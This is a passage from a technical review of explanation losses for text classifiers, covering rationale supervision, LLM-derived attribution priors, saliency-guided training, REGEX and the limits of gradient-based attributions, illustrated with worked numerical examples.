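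The same problem affects Joshi and colleagues' most practical claim, that 30 minutes of marking words helps about as much as 24 hours of labelling new reviews. They estimate that 30 minutes is enough to mark 16 reviews and 24 hours to label 615. In the same experiment, adding four labelled reviews to a training set of 1,000 lowered the contrast-set score from 71.8 to 68.2 per cent. Four reviews are unlikely to have done that, so differences of this size are probably noise. They left faithfulness to future work, so their results concern accuracy alone.

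### Targets from a larger language model

A language model can produce a target for every text without human work. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (December 2025) uses targets derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to train the much smaller RoBERTa. The task is to sort short requests, such as questions to a bank, into 64, 77 or 150 categories.

The researchers first scored words by applying LIME to Llama and found that easily confused categories shared many top words. For a request to set an alarm, the top words might be "set" and "alarm". Training on those words doesn't help a classifier recognise a request to check an alarm, where the distinguishing word is "check".

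Their alternative, class-aware attribution priors (CAP), puts the task instructions and the full list of categories in Llama's prompt. A program then makes 100 copies of each request with random words missing, and records the probability $p_i$ that Llama gives to the correct category for each copy. It converts this to $z_i=-1/\log p_i$ and looks for word scores $\alpha$ that add up to the $z_i$ as closely as possible:

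$$\alpha=\arg\min_\alpha\ \sum_i(z_i-\alpha^{\top}m_i)^2+0.1\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$$

The vector $m_i$ has a 1 for each word present in copy $i$ and a 0 for each missing word. Stacking these vectors into a matrix $M$ gives the linear equations $(M^{\top}M+0.1I)\alpha=M^{\top}z$, which have a single solution.

Take the request "check my alarm", with invented probabilities and each possible copy used once:

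| Words kept | Probability of "query alarm" | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| check, alarm | 0.90 | 9.49 |
| my, alarm | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| check, my | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| alarm | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| check | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| my | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Solving the equations gives "check" a score of 2.87, "alarm" 3.01 and "my" −1.34. The method finds both words that matter, but one copy largely determines the answer because its $z$ is more than three times the sum of the others. The researchers chose a logarithm because some probabilities are extremely small, but this formula reduces the differences between small probabilities and enlarges those between probabilities near 1. At a probability of 0.99, for example, $z$ would be 99.5. The scores therefore depend mainly on copies for which Llama is almost certain.

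The hybrid target combines the CAP scores with LIME scores from Llama and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa trained normally on the same data. The program normalises all three and takes either their average or their maximum for each word. It then trains a new RoBERTa to minimise the cross-entropy plus the squared distance between this target and the new model's normalised integrated gradients, with a weight of 1 on the distance.

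With five training examples per category, test accuracy was as follows:

| Target | HWU64 (64 categories) | Banking77 (77) | Clinc150 (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| Earlier RoBERTa's integrated gradients | 77.0 | 79.1 | 89.6 |
| CAP | 76.6 | 78.8 | 89.2 |
| Hybrid | 79.1 | 78.6 | 89.7 |

The earlier RoBERTa learned from the same labels as the new one, so its gradients contain no knowledge from Llama or from people. Yet using those gradients alone as the target produced the best result of the four on Banking77 and nearly all of the gain on Clinc150. The hybrid target was clearly better only on HWU64, and only with the maximum; with the average it reached 77.4 per cent. The paper does not report how much these figures vary across training runs. They support using an explanation loss when data are scarce, but they are weak evidence that Llama's knowledge caused the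 gain. With all the training data, accuracy on Banking77 rose from 92.6 to 93.5 per cent.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite test requests by adding or substituting keywords from a similar category. With full training data, accuracy on these rewritten Banking77 requests rose from 70.3 to 85.0 per cent. They had used CAP to choose the keywords, which may favour a classifier trained on CAP's scores. This objection doesn't apply to about half the improvement, because using the earlier RoBERTa's gradients alone raised accuracy to 77.9 per cent. The prompt for substitutions also told GPT-4o to produce a request that belongs to the new category. If the original label still counted as correct, a classifier that assigned the request to its new category would be marked wrong.

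The faithfulness scores improved too. On Banking77 with full data, comprehensiveness rose from 56.7 to 68.2 and sufficiency fell from 35.9 to 24.0. Both scores are differences in probability, expressed as percentages of the original probability $p(x)$. The language model's target made more difference here than it did for accuracy. CAP alone reached 68.0 and 24.3, against 61.8 and 32.8 for the earlier RoBERTa's gradients. The new classifier may have more accurate attributions, or it may depend more heavily on a few keywords, which would also make deleting them more damaging. Deleting random words from each classifier's input would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

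### Rationales without gradient training

Two other studies from 2025 used human rationales without training gradients, with mixed results. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) trained the attention weights in the last layer to match the marked words. It tested four models of similar size on 14 versions of six datasets. Average performance rose on 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo.

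That is 27 of 56 combinations, about what chance would produce if the training had no effect. Kamp and colleagues also estimated how consistent the gains were across three training runs, and their percentages imply a consistent gain in only 10 of the 56. BERT accounted for half of those and for the most striking result, a 14 per cent rise in F1 score when recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics. The other three models showed no such gain on new topics.

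Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, trained classifiers on pathology reports to identify which of 69 sites a cancer began in. They used no explanation loss, but added about 97,000 passages that specialists had highlighted to the training data, each as a separate short example. As a control, they added the same number of complete reports instead.

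| Training data | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, model with phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5 | 90.0 |
| Reports and highlighted passages | 88.8 | 90.4 |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3 | 90.8 |

Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who mainly wants accuracy should label more documents. Their control matches the number of examples, not the specialists' time, so it doesn't show which approach takes less of that time. When they added only 100 to 1,000 passages for ten common cancers, overall performance generally fell.

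Another of their experiments suggests why human rationales may be poor targets for gradients as well. They deleted the highlighted words from the training reports, then tested the resulting classifiers on full reports. Accuracy was 88.1 per cent for the standard model and 90.0 for the other, almost the same as before. The unmarked text evidently contained enough information for the classifiers to learn the diagnosis. A loss that pushed gradients on all unmarked words to zero would penalise a classifier for using that information, even where it is medically sound.

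### What an accuracy gain proves

An explanation loss can raise a classifier's accuracy without basing its predictions on better evidence. This is because any additional training objective can act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. One way to test for this is to repeat the training with deliberately wrong rationales and check whether accuracy still rises.

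The closest such test of gradient training comes from images, not text. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined models that answer questions about pictures. They used a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. Two existing methods, HINT and SCR, train the gradients to be larger on image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues ran both again with wrong regions:

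| Regions used as the target | Test accuracy with HINT | Test accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, chosen afresh in each pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Using the right regions made no measurable difference to accuracy. All the versions lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84 per cent to between 70 and 76, which suggests that they worked by weakening what the model had learned about which answers were common. Training with a penalty that pushed every answer's score towards zero reached 48.9 per cent without using any regions. On a benchmark where the common answers stayed the same, training with the relevant regions reduced accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

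The nearest equivalent for text uses written explanations instead of gradients. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model Mistral-7B to rate conversations and explain each rating in writing. In some versions, random words replaced the explanations. When these words came from the vocabulary of the real explanations, the model still predicted ratings better than one trained on ratings alone. On the paper's expert-rated conversations, the mean squared error for naturalness was 0.0175 with ratings alone, 0.0141 with random words drawn according to their frequency, and 0.0117 with real explanations.

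Those random words, which were unrelated to the conversation, produced about 60 per cent of the improvement on this test set and between 20 and 40 per cent on the other six. Shah and colleagues suggest that the words acted as regularising noise. But noise can't fully account for the improvement, because random dictionary words helped little and did no better than ratings alone on several test sets. The real explanations gave the best results on every test set, so their content also mattered.

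A similar control for gradient training on text would mark as many random words in each text as the real rationale marks, and tune $\lambda$ just as carefully. Joshi and colleagues compared their classifiers with ordinary training, which can't separate the effect of the marks from that of adding a second loss. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* doesn't test a random target either, although the success of the earlier RoBERTa's gradients suggests that much of the paper's accuracy gain didn't need outside knowledge.

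Even if training on real rationales improves accuracy more than training on random ones, the classifier could still rely on words that its gradients no longer show. A classifier may also become easier to explain without becoming more accurate.

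## Training gradients without human labels

Without marked words, word lists or a larger model, an explanation loss can take its target from the classifier's own attributions or from a general rule such as keeping gradients small. These targets add no information about the task, so the aim is to make the classifier easier to explain without making it less accurate. They also don't separate shortcuts from proper reasons. For example, if "movie" has the largest gradient in a film review, a target taken from the classifier's own gradients will mark "movie" as important.

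### Keeping every gradient small

Drucker and LeCun's original penalty needs no target, because it lowers the gradient at every input. Researchers later used it mainly against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell$, so the worst change of length $\varepsilon$ gives

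$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x)\rVert_2$$

Lowering the gradient norm therefore limits how much harm a small change can do.

The evidence for the penalty on its own comes from image classifiers. Ross and Doshi-Velez found in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that the penalty protected classifiers at least as well as adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. People also found the alterations that fooled these classifiers easier to interpret. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* reports consistent accuracy gains with the original penalty and with a variant that penalises the gradient of a random combination of the logits.

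Shrinking the gradients doesn't by itself make an explanation clearer, because halving every gradient leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. Ross tried penalising the sum of the gradients' absolute values, which in a linear model drives many weights to exactly zero. On images, this did not make the gradients significantly sparser than the usual squared penalty did. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that the penalty smooths the model's behaviour under one class label at a time, which leaves the model open to fragile features specific to that class.

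### Saliency guided training

A more selective method reduces the influence of the words that already have low gradients. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, reasoned that if gradients describe a model faithfully, irrelevant words should have gradients near zero. For each batch of texts, their program does the following:

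1. It computes the gradient of the output at each word's embedding and adds up the gradient's components to get one score per word.
2. It replaces the lowest-scoring words, each with the nearest high-scoring word before it.
3. It runs the original text $x$ and the altered text $\tilde x$ through the network and updates the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

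The KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are. Ismail and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 throughout and replaced 60 to 80 per cent of the words, depending on the dataset. They also tried deleting the words, or replacing them with random words or special markers, but repeating high-scoring words worked best.

Suppose "gorgeous" and "witty" score highest in "gorgeous film with a witty script". The altered text is then "gorgeous gorgeous gorgeous gorgeous witty witty". If the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the original and 0.80 for the altered text, the KL divergence is 0.094. Training might raise the probability for the altered text to 0.93, which lowers the divergence to 0.003.

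This loss compares outputs, and the gradients only determine which words to replace. It therefore needs no double backpropagation, but it needs extra passes through the network and twice the memory. On the small images of CIFAR-10, training took about 2.6 hours instead of 47 minutes.

Comparing outputs has an advantage over matching gradients to a target because it directly penalizes reliance on the replaced words. If "film" has a low gradient but strongly affects the prediction, replacing it changes the output and raises the loss. The network can lower the loss by relying less on "film", but it can also learn to give the strange, repetitive altered texts the same answer as the originals while still relying on "film" in real reviews.

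Ismail and colleagues tested the method on three datasets from the ERASER benchmark: film reviews (Movies), claims to check against a source text (FEVER) and sentence pairs (e-SNLI). Their classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. These are the scores for the plain gradient, averaged over five runs:

| | Movies | FEVER | e-SNLI |
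|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.117 |
| Comprehensiveness, guided training | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.126 |
| Comprehensiveness, random words | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Sufficiency, ordinary training | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.420 |
| Sufficiency, guided training | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.387 |
| Sufficiency, random words | 0.294 | 0.003 | 0.366 |

The results were best on the film reviews, where both scores improved and were far better than those of random words. Integrated gradients also improved, from 0.265 to 0.306 in comprehensiveness and from 0.054 to 0.002 in sufficiency, although the program never used them to choose words. The sufficiency gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training loss is almost the same as the sufficiency measure. Both compare the output for the full text with the output when mainly the top-ranked words remain.

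On the other two datasets, random words had better sufficiency than the words ranked highest by gradient, even after guided training. Ismail and colleagues suggest that shrinking a sentence so much may itself disrupt the prediction. The sentence pairs average only 16 tokens, so keeping the top 10 per cent leaves one or two. On FEVER, removing words changed the predictions so little that all the scores are close to zero.

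Each dataset and measure has only one score for random words, rather than one for each way of training, so the scores don't show whether guided training also improved their sufficiency. It could have, because guided training shows the network many texts with most of their words replaced, and the network may have become better at handling such texts in general. Part of the improvement on Movies would then have nothing to do with the gradients.

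The training did not visibly reduce accuracy on text. Accuracy rose from 88.9 to 89.8 per cent on Movies, from 72.3 to 72.6 on FEVER and from 90.3 to 90.7 on e-SNLI. The Movies test set has only 200 reviews, so the gain there is about two more reviews classified correctly.

### REGEX

Two years later, Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, combined the gradient penalty with a form of guided training and applied both to BERT. Their method, REGEX, minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

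| Loss | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1 | Wrong predictions |
| Gradient penalty | 0.01 | The gradient norm of the cross-entropy, and large weights |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.5 | The largest change in output that a tiny shift of the embeddings can cause |
| Attention alignment | 0.01 | Differences between attention and integrated gradients |

For virtual adversarial training, the program takes two steps to search for the shift that most disrupts the model's output, then trains the model to give the same output with and without that shift. This needs no correct label because the model's own output is the reference.

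The attention alignment loss starts from integrated gradients, computed with 50 steps. The program masks the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores and computes

$$D_{KL}\big(a(x);IG(x)\big)+D_{KL}\big(a(\tilde x);IG(x)\big)$$

where $a$ is the attention from the classification token to the other tokens. Li and colleagues describe this as keeping the outputs for masked and unmasked texts alike, but the formula compares only attention with attributions. They put the training time at 2.1 times the usual. That is surprisingly little for a method that needs 50 gradients per text, unless the program reuses the scores across updates.

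Accuracy changed little on texts from the same source as the training texts. F1 fell slightly on SST (short film reviews) and Yelp, and rose on IMDB (long film reviews) and three sets of Amazon reviews. On texts from another source, F1 fell in nine of twelve pairings of training and test sets and rose in three. The largest fall was from 64.6 to 61.0, for a classifier trained on music reviews and tested on grocery reviews.

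To test faithfulness, Li and colleagues used the reversed and normalised sufficiency scale, where higher is better and 0 means that the highlighted words do no better than an empty text. They also divided comprehensiveness by $p(x)-p(\emptyset)$. Unlike Ismail and colleagues, they scored random words separately for each way of training. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training and then for REGEX:

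| Data | F1 | Sufficiency, random words | Sufficiency, integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness, random words | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 90.1 → 89.7 | .38 → .30 | .41 → .49 | .19 → .22 | .26 → .43 |
| IMDB | 91.1 → 91.3 | .32 → .34 | .36 → .53 | .16 → .17 | .24 → .32 |
| Yelp | 96.9 → 96.1 | .23 → .35 | .25 → .53 | .12 → .10 | .16 → .23 |
| Amazon music | 70.6 → 72.4 | .34 → .50 | .39 → .62 | .13 → .18 | .17 → .24 |
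| Amazon groceries | 70.2 → 71.3 | .25 → .55 | .27 → .52 | .20 → .15 | .25 → .17 |
| Amazon instruments | 71.5 → 72.9 | .16 → .52 | .17 → .58 | .26 → .16 | .29 → .19 |

The first three rows support the method. On SST and IMDB, random words did about the same or worse on sufficiency after REGEX, while integrated gradients improved on both measures. On Yelp, random words gained 0.12 in sufficiency and integrated gradients gained 0.28.

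### What the random words show

On the grocery reviews, however, integrated gradients no longer did better than random words on sufficiency. Their sufficiency rose from 0.27 to 0.52, but that of random words rose even more, to 0.55, so the increase is not evidence of greater faithfulness. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients fell from 0.25 to 0.17, close to the 0.15 of random words.

This is probably because the classifier learned to tolerate missing words. REGEX trains it on texts with some tokens masked, and trains it to keep its output steady when the embeddings shift. A classifier that gives nearly the same answer whichever words remain will have high sufficiency for any selection, including a random one. Deleting the highlighted words will also change its output less, which lowers comprehensiveness. The scores for musical instruments changed in the same way.

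The normalisation allows another explanation. Suppose the full text has a probability of 0.90, an empty text 0.50 and a few random words 0.60, which gives a sufficiency of 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If training raises the probability for the random words to 0.72, the score rises to 0.55. The score also rises to 0.55 if the random words stay at 0.60 and the empty text falls to about 0.23. The lower empty-text probability would also reduce normalised comprehensiveness, even if deleting words had the same effect as before. Unnormalised scores would show which change happened. In either case, an attribution can still be compared fairly with random words on the same classifier, because both scores have the same denominator.

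On the grocery reviews, some other attribution methods improved relative to random words. Comprehensiveness fell for random words, but it rose from 0.42 to 0.50 for attention multiplied by its gradient. It also rose from 0.15 to 0.52 for DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. For plain attention, it fell from 0.31 to 0.14. The alignment loss trains plain attention to match integrated gradients, and on these reviews both ended up about as good as random words.

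Erasure tests are more meaningful when a model tolerates missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on masked texts so that a deleted word is no longer an unfamiliar input. Even then, a rise in sufficiency needs to be compared with a random baseline on the same model.

### Where the gain came from

Li and colleagues also retrained with parts of the method removed, using SST for both training and testing. "Robustness training" here means the gradient penalty and virtual adversarial training together.

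| Training on SST | F1 | Sufficiency, integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients | Sufficiency, DeepLIFT | Comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | .41 | .26 | .42 | .25 |
| Full REGEX | 89.7 | .49 | .43 | .71 | .52 |
| No robustness training | 90.6 | .42 | .20 | .42 | .17 |
| No attention alignment | 85.2 | .54 | .39 | .64 | .44 |

Without robustness training, the scores were no better than after ordinary training, and comprehensiveness was worse for all five attribution methods. Most of the gain therefore came from making the classifier robust, and aligning attention with attributions achieved little on its own. The alignment may have protected accuracy, since F1 fell to 85.2 without it, but the standard deviation between runs was large, at 2.8.

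Removing only one of the two kinds of robustness training lowered sufficiency more than removing both did. Li and colleagues suggest that the two methods interact or that the results vary between runs. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients fell from 0.43 to 0.24 without virtual adversarial training, but only to 0.40 without the gradient penalty.

Robustness training doesn't reliably raise such scores elsewhere. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) trained 32 BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on texts that attackers had altered. A classifier scored higher the fewer top-ranked words they had to mask before its prediction changed. For BERT on short film reviews, the score hardly moved, from 49.1 to between 45.4 and 49.9. On a set of online comments, it rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack used in training. They argue that masking scores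 are suitable for comparing explanations of one model, but not for comparing different models.

REGEX made attributions more stable. Li and colleagues trained the same classifier from four random starting points and compared the 25 per cent of words ranked highest by attention times its gradient. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. Overlap between pairs of classifiers was 0.41 to 0.56 with REGEX and 0.33 to 0.44 without it. On average, two classifiers shared about two thirds of their top words with REGEX and about half without it. Stability is useful to anyone who reads the explanations, but classifiers with different starting points may rely on different words, in which case faithful attributions should differ too.

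### Targets that don't come from gradients

Some methods that need no human labels train another part of the model instead of the gradients. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) trained BERT-type classifiers to match their attention to scores from TextRank, a method for finding keywords. TextRank links words that occur near each other in a text and gives a high score to words with many links to other high-scoring words. It uses neither the classifier nor the labels.

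Average F1 stayed the same on three of five datasets and fell by 0.01 and 0.02 on the others. Chrysostomou and Aletras then deleted words in order of importance until the prediction changed. In 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method, they had to delete fewer words than before. For attention on medical abstracts, the share of words deleted fell from 25 to 14 per cent. Integrated gradients, which the loss didn't train, also improved, for example from 42 to 33 per cent on the same abstracts.

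The risk here is fragility rather than tolerance, because a classifier whose predictions change easily also does well on this test. Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted random words only when testing the ordinary classifiers, so their results can't distinguish better attributions from more fragile predictions. They also chose $\lambda$ by the erasure score on held-out data, which favours values that make predictions easy to reverse.

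Another approach tries to keep the information about each word separate inside the network. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, used a loss called tying:

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i-e_i\rVert_2^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $h_i$ is its vector after the network has mixed in information from the other tokens. Keeping the two close limits the mixing. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average correlation between four attribution methods rose from 0.28 to 0.60 on short film reviews, while F1 went from 0.83 to 0.82. On three other datasets the correlation rose by between 0.15 and 0.26. Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest setting that stayed within 3 F1 points of ordinary training on held-out data, so their procedure limited the accuracy cost in advance.

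Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between methods is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because the methods could all make the same mistake. They found that agreement was lower on texts the classifier learned easily than on ambiguous ones. They attribute this to easy texts containing many cues for the same label, so that small changes barely affect the output and the gradients carry little information.

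A loss can also train the property that makes a simple explanation accurate. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, sampled $m$ points $x'_j$ around each input, fitted the best linear model $\beta$ to the classifier's outputs there, and penalised the remaining error:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j)-\beta^{\top}x'_j\big)^2$$

This penalty allows large gradients if they predict the output nearby. In the linear example with weights of 2.0 for "terrible" and 1.0 for "Tuesday", the penalty on the logit is zero, while the squared gradient norm is 5. The loss is close to a definition of faithfulness that requires scores to predict what happens when the input changes.

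Plumb and colleagues tested this loss on tables of data, not text. Explanations from LIME and a similar method predicted the model's outputs for nearby inputs at least 25 per cent better, and the model's accuracy was similar or slightly better. In a user study, people found it easier to change a prediction using these explanations. Applying the method to text would take a lot of computation, because the linear fit needs at least as many sample points as input features. Their tables had at most 102 features, while the embeddings of a 100-token text in BERT contain 76,800 numbers. They offer a version that needs less computation because it varies one feature at a time, but small shifts of an embedding would still reveal little about the effect of deleting a whole word.

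The December 2025 experiment trained a new RoBERTa using an earlier RoBERTa's integrated gradients as the target. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains language models to name, in writing, the word that most influenced their prediction. For images, *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with an explanation loss, because an attribution that stays stable under attack can still point to a misleading region.

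## Why a small gradient need not mean an unused word

Gradient-based explanation losses assume that a word with a small gradient has little effect on the prediction. This is true of a linear classifier but can fail in a network with several layers. This is because a gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in an embedding, and removing a word is a large change.

### What a gradient determines

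Let $f$ be the output, $x$ the embeddings of a text and $\delta$ a change to them. If $f$ is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(\xi)\,\delta$$

where $H(\xi)$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point $\xi$ between $x$ and $x+\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the last term shrinks faster than the one before it, so the gradient is enough to predict tiny changes. For a large $\delta$ the last term can be any size. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use the same identity to show that this term is exactly the error of a gradient estimate when someone masks tokens in a language model. They also give a minimum for the error when all the curvatures are far from zero, but this is wrong if some curvatures are positive and others negative, because they can cancel.

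The gradient for a word can take any value without changing the model's predictions with and without that word. Let $x=1$ if the word is present and $x=0$ if it is not, and let $f(x)$ be the prediction. Adding $k\,x(x-1)$ to $f$ leaves $f(1)$ and $f(0)$ unchanged but changes the slope at $x=1$ by $k$, which can be any number.

### Saturation

Suppose a word enters the classifier through the term

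$$f(x)=\tanh\big(10(x-0.5)\big),\qquad f'(x)=10\big(1-\tanh^2(10(x-0.5))\big)$$

At $x=1$ the term is 0.9999 and its slope is only 0.0018. Removing the word lowers the term by 2.0, to −0.9999, while input times gradient predicts a fall of 0.0018. The term has saturated, meaning it has reached a flat part of its curve. Nearly all the change happens around $x=0.5$, where the slope is 10.

By completeness, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero recover the full change:

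$$IG=(1-0)\int_0^1 f'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=f(1)-f(0)\approx 2.0$$

A sum over ten equally spaced points gives 2.004, but five points give only 1.72.

Second derivatives at $x=1$ help much less. Pramanik and colleagues argue that second-order methods remain informative when gradients vanish, but here the second derivative is also small, at −0.036. Including it raises the predicted fall from 0.0018 to only 0.020, a hundredth of the true value. The full method of Pramanik and colleagues would detect the effect, because it also masks each token and measures how the output changes.

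Saturation also means that a gradient penalty can make a classifier rely on a word more. Replace the 10 in the example with a trainable steepness $k$. The slope at $x=1$ is then $k(1-\tanh^2(k/2))$, and removing the word lowers the term by $2\tanh(k/2)$:

| Steepness $k$ | Slope at $x=1$ | Fall when the word is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.93 |
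| 10 | 0.002 | 2.00 |

The gradient is greatest when the steepness $k$ is about 1.54. If $k$ starts below that value, penalising the gradient lowers $k$ and the word matters less, as intended. If $k$ starts at 2, the same penalty raises it, so the gradient shrinks while the word's effect grows.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients solve the saturation problem only if the baseline represents the word's absence. In the example, that baseline is zero, which gives a score of 2.0. A baseline of 0.5 gives 1.0, and a baseline of 0.9 gives 0.0006. Each score correctly measures the change from its baseline, but only the first measures the effect of removing the word.

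No single embedding is the obvious choice to represent a missing word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) lists four candidates: zero, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding. Madsen and colleagues prefer the mask token because their model learned during training to treat it as missing information. However, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) points out that this token doesn't appear during a classifier's fine-tuning.

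A baseline that looks neutral may not produce a neutral output. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), an input of 100 mask tokens gave an output of 0.07, while 100 padding tokens gave 1.12. A single mask token gave 1.36 and a single padding token gave 1.40, so neither baseline was neutral for very short texts.

The choice of baseline has a large effect on the scores. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, tested the mask and padding tokens as baselines on BERT with short film reviews. Integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.345 with the mask token and 0.235 with the padding token. Input times gradient, which uses neither token, scored 0.092. Bastings and colleagues planted a token that determined the label in long film reviews. Integrated gradients ranked that token first in 99 per cent of cases with the mask baseline, 59 per cent with zero and 28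 per cent with padding.

Even with a suitable baseline, one score can't describe the whole function. The straight line $2x-1$ also rises from −1 to 1, so it has the same integrated gradient as the saturated term, although its slope at $x=1$ is about a thousand times larger. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, score each input using only that input's function. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, these scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output responds to changes near the input. This is a worst-case result over the class, so it doesn't show that the scores are usually wrong. Plain gradients avoid this problem for infinitesimal changes, but not for larger ones.

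### A shift that changes every logit

The gradient of a single logit has a further problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive from the softmax. Take any function $g$ of the input and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde f_c(x)=f_c(x)+g(x)$. The probabilities stay the same because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels:

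$$\tilde p_c=\frac{e^{f_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{f_k+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{f_k}}=p_c$$

But every logit gradient changes:

$$\nabla\tilde f_c=\nabla f_c+\nabla g$$

Since $g$ can be any function, the gradient of one logit can take any value without affecting a single prediction.

For example, let the "positive" logit be $2x_{\text{gorgeous}}$ and the "negative" logit $-x_{\text{gorgeous}}$, so that "movie" has no influence. Now add $g=3x_{\text{movie}}-2x_{\text{gorgeous}}$ to both:

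| Output | Gradient at "gorgeous", before → after | Gradient at "movie", before → after |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" logit | 2 → 0 | 0 → 3 |
| "Negative" logit | −1 → −3 | 0 → 3 |
| Difference between the logits | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |

With both words present, the probability of "positive" is 0.953 before and after the shift, and removing "movie" doesn't change it. But the gradient of the "positive" logit marks only "movie". Integrated gradients of that logit also mark only "movie", because removing the word lowers the logit by 3. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that erasure tests measure probabilities or accuracy rather than logits.

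In BERT, adding the same 768 numbers to the output weights of every class adds the same function of the text to every logit. This shift leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, so the cross-entropy can't counteract it, however small $\lambda$ is. An explanation loss on the gradient of one logit can therefore fall while the classifier's predictions stay the same on every text, including texts with words removed.

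A weighted sum of logits avoids the problem if its weights add to zero, because the contributions of $g$ cancel. Examples are the difference between two logits and one logit minus the average of all of them. Anything computed from the probabilities also avoids it, including the cross-entropy and the sum of log-probabilities that Ross and colleagues used. A two-class classifier with a single logit doesn't have the problem, because its probability determines that logit.

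The gradients of the probability and the cross-entropy still shrink as the classifier becomes confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random variation from training can then dominate these gradients. The difference between two logits avoids both this shrinkage and the shift. But with many classes, it compares the predicted class with only one alternative, so a word that rules out the other classes may get a score of zero.

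Choosing a better output doesn't fix every problem with the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapid wave $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss can change its gradient a lot. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient can change by as much as 10.

### Redundant words

A word can also have a small gradient because another word provides the same evidence. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example $f=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$, where the output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1. If each input is 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent, both gradients are zero when both words are present. Removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

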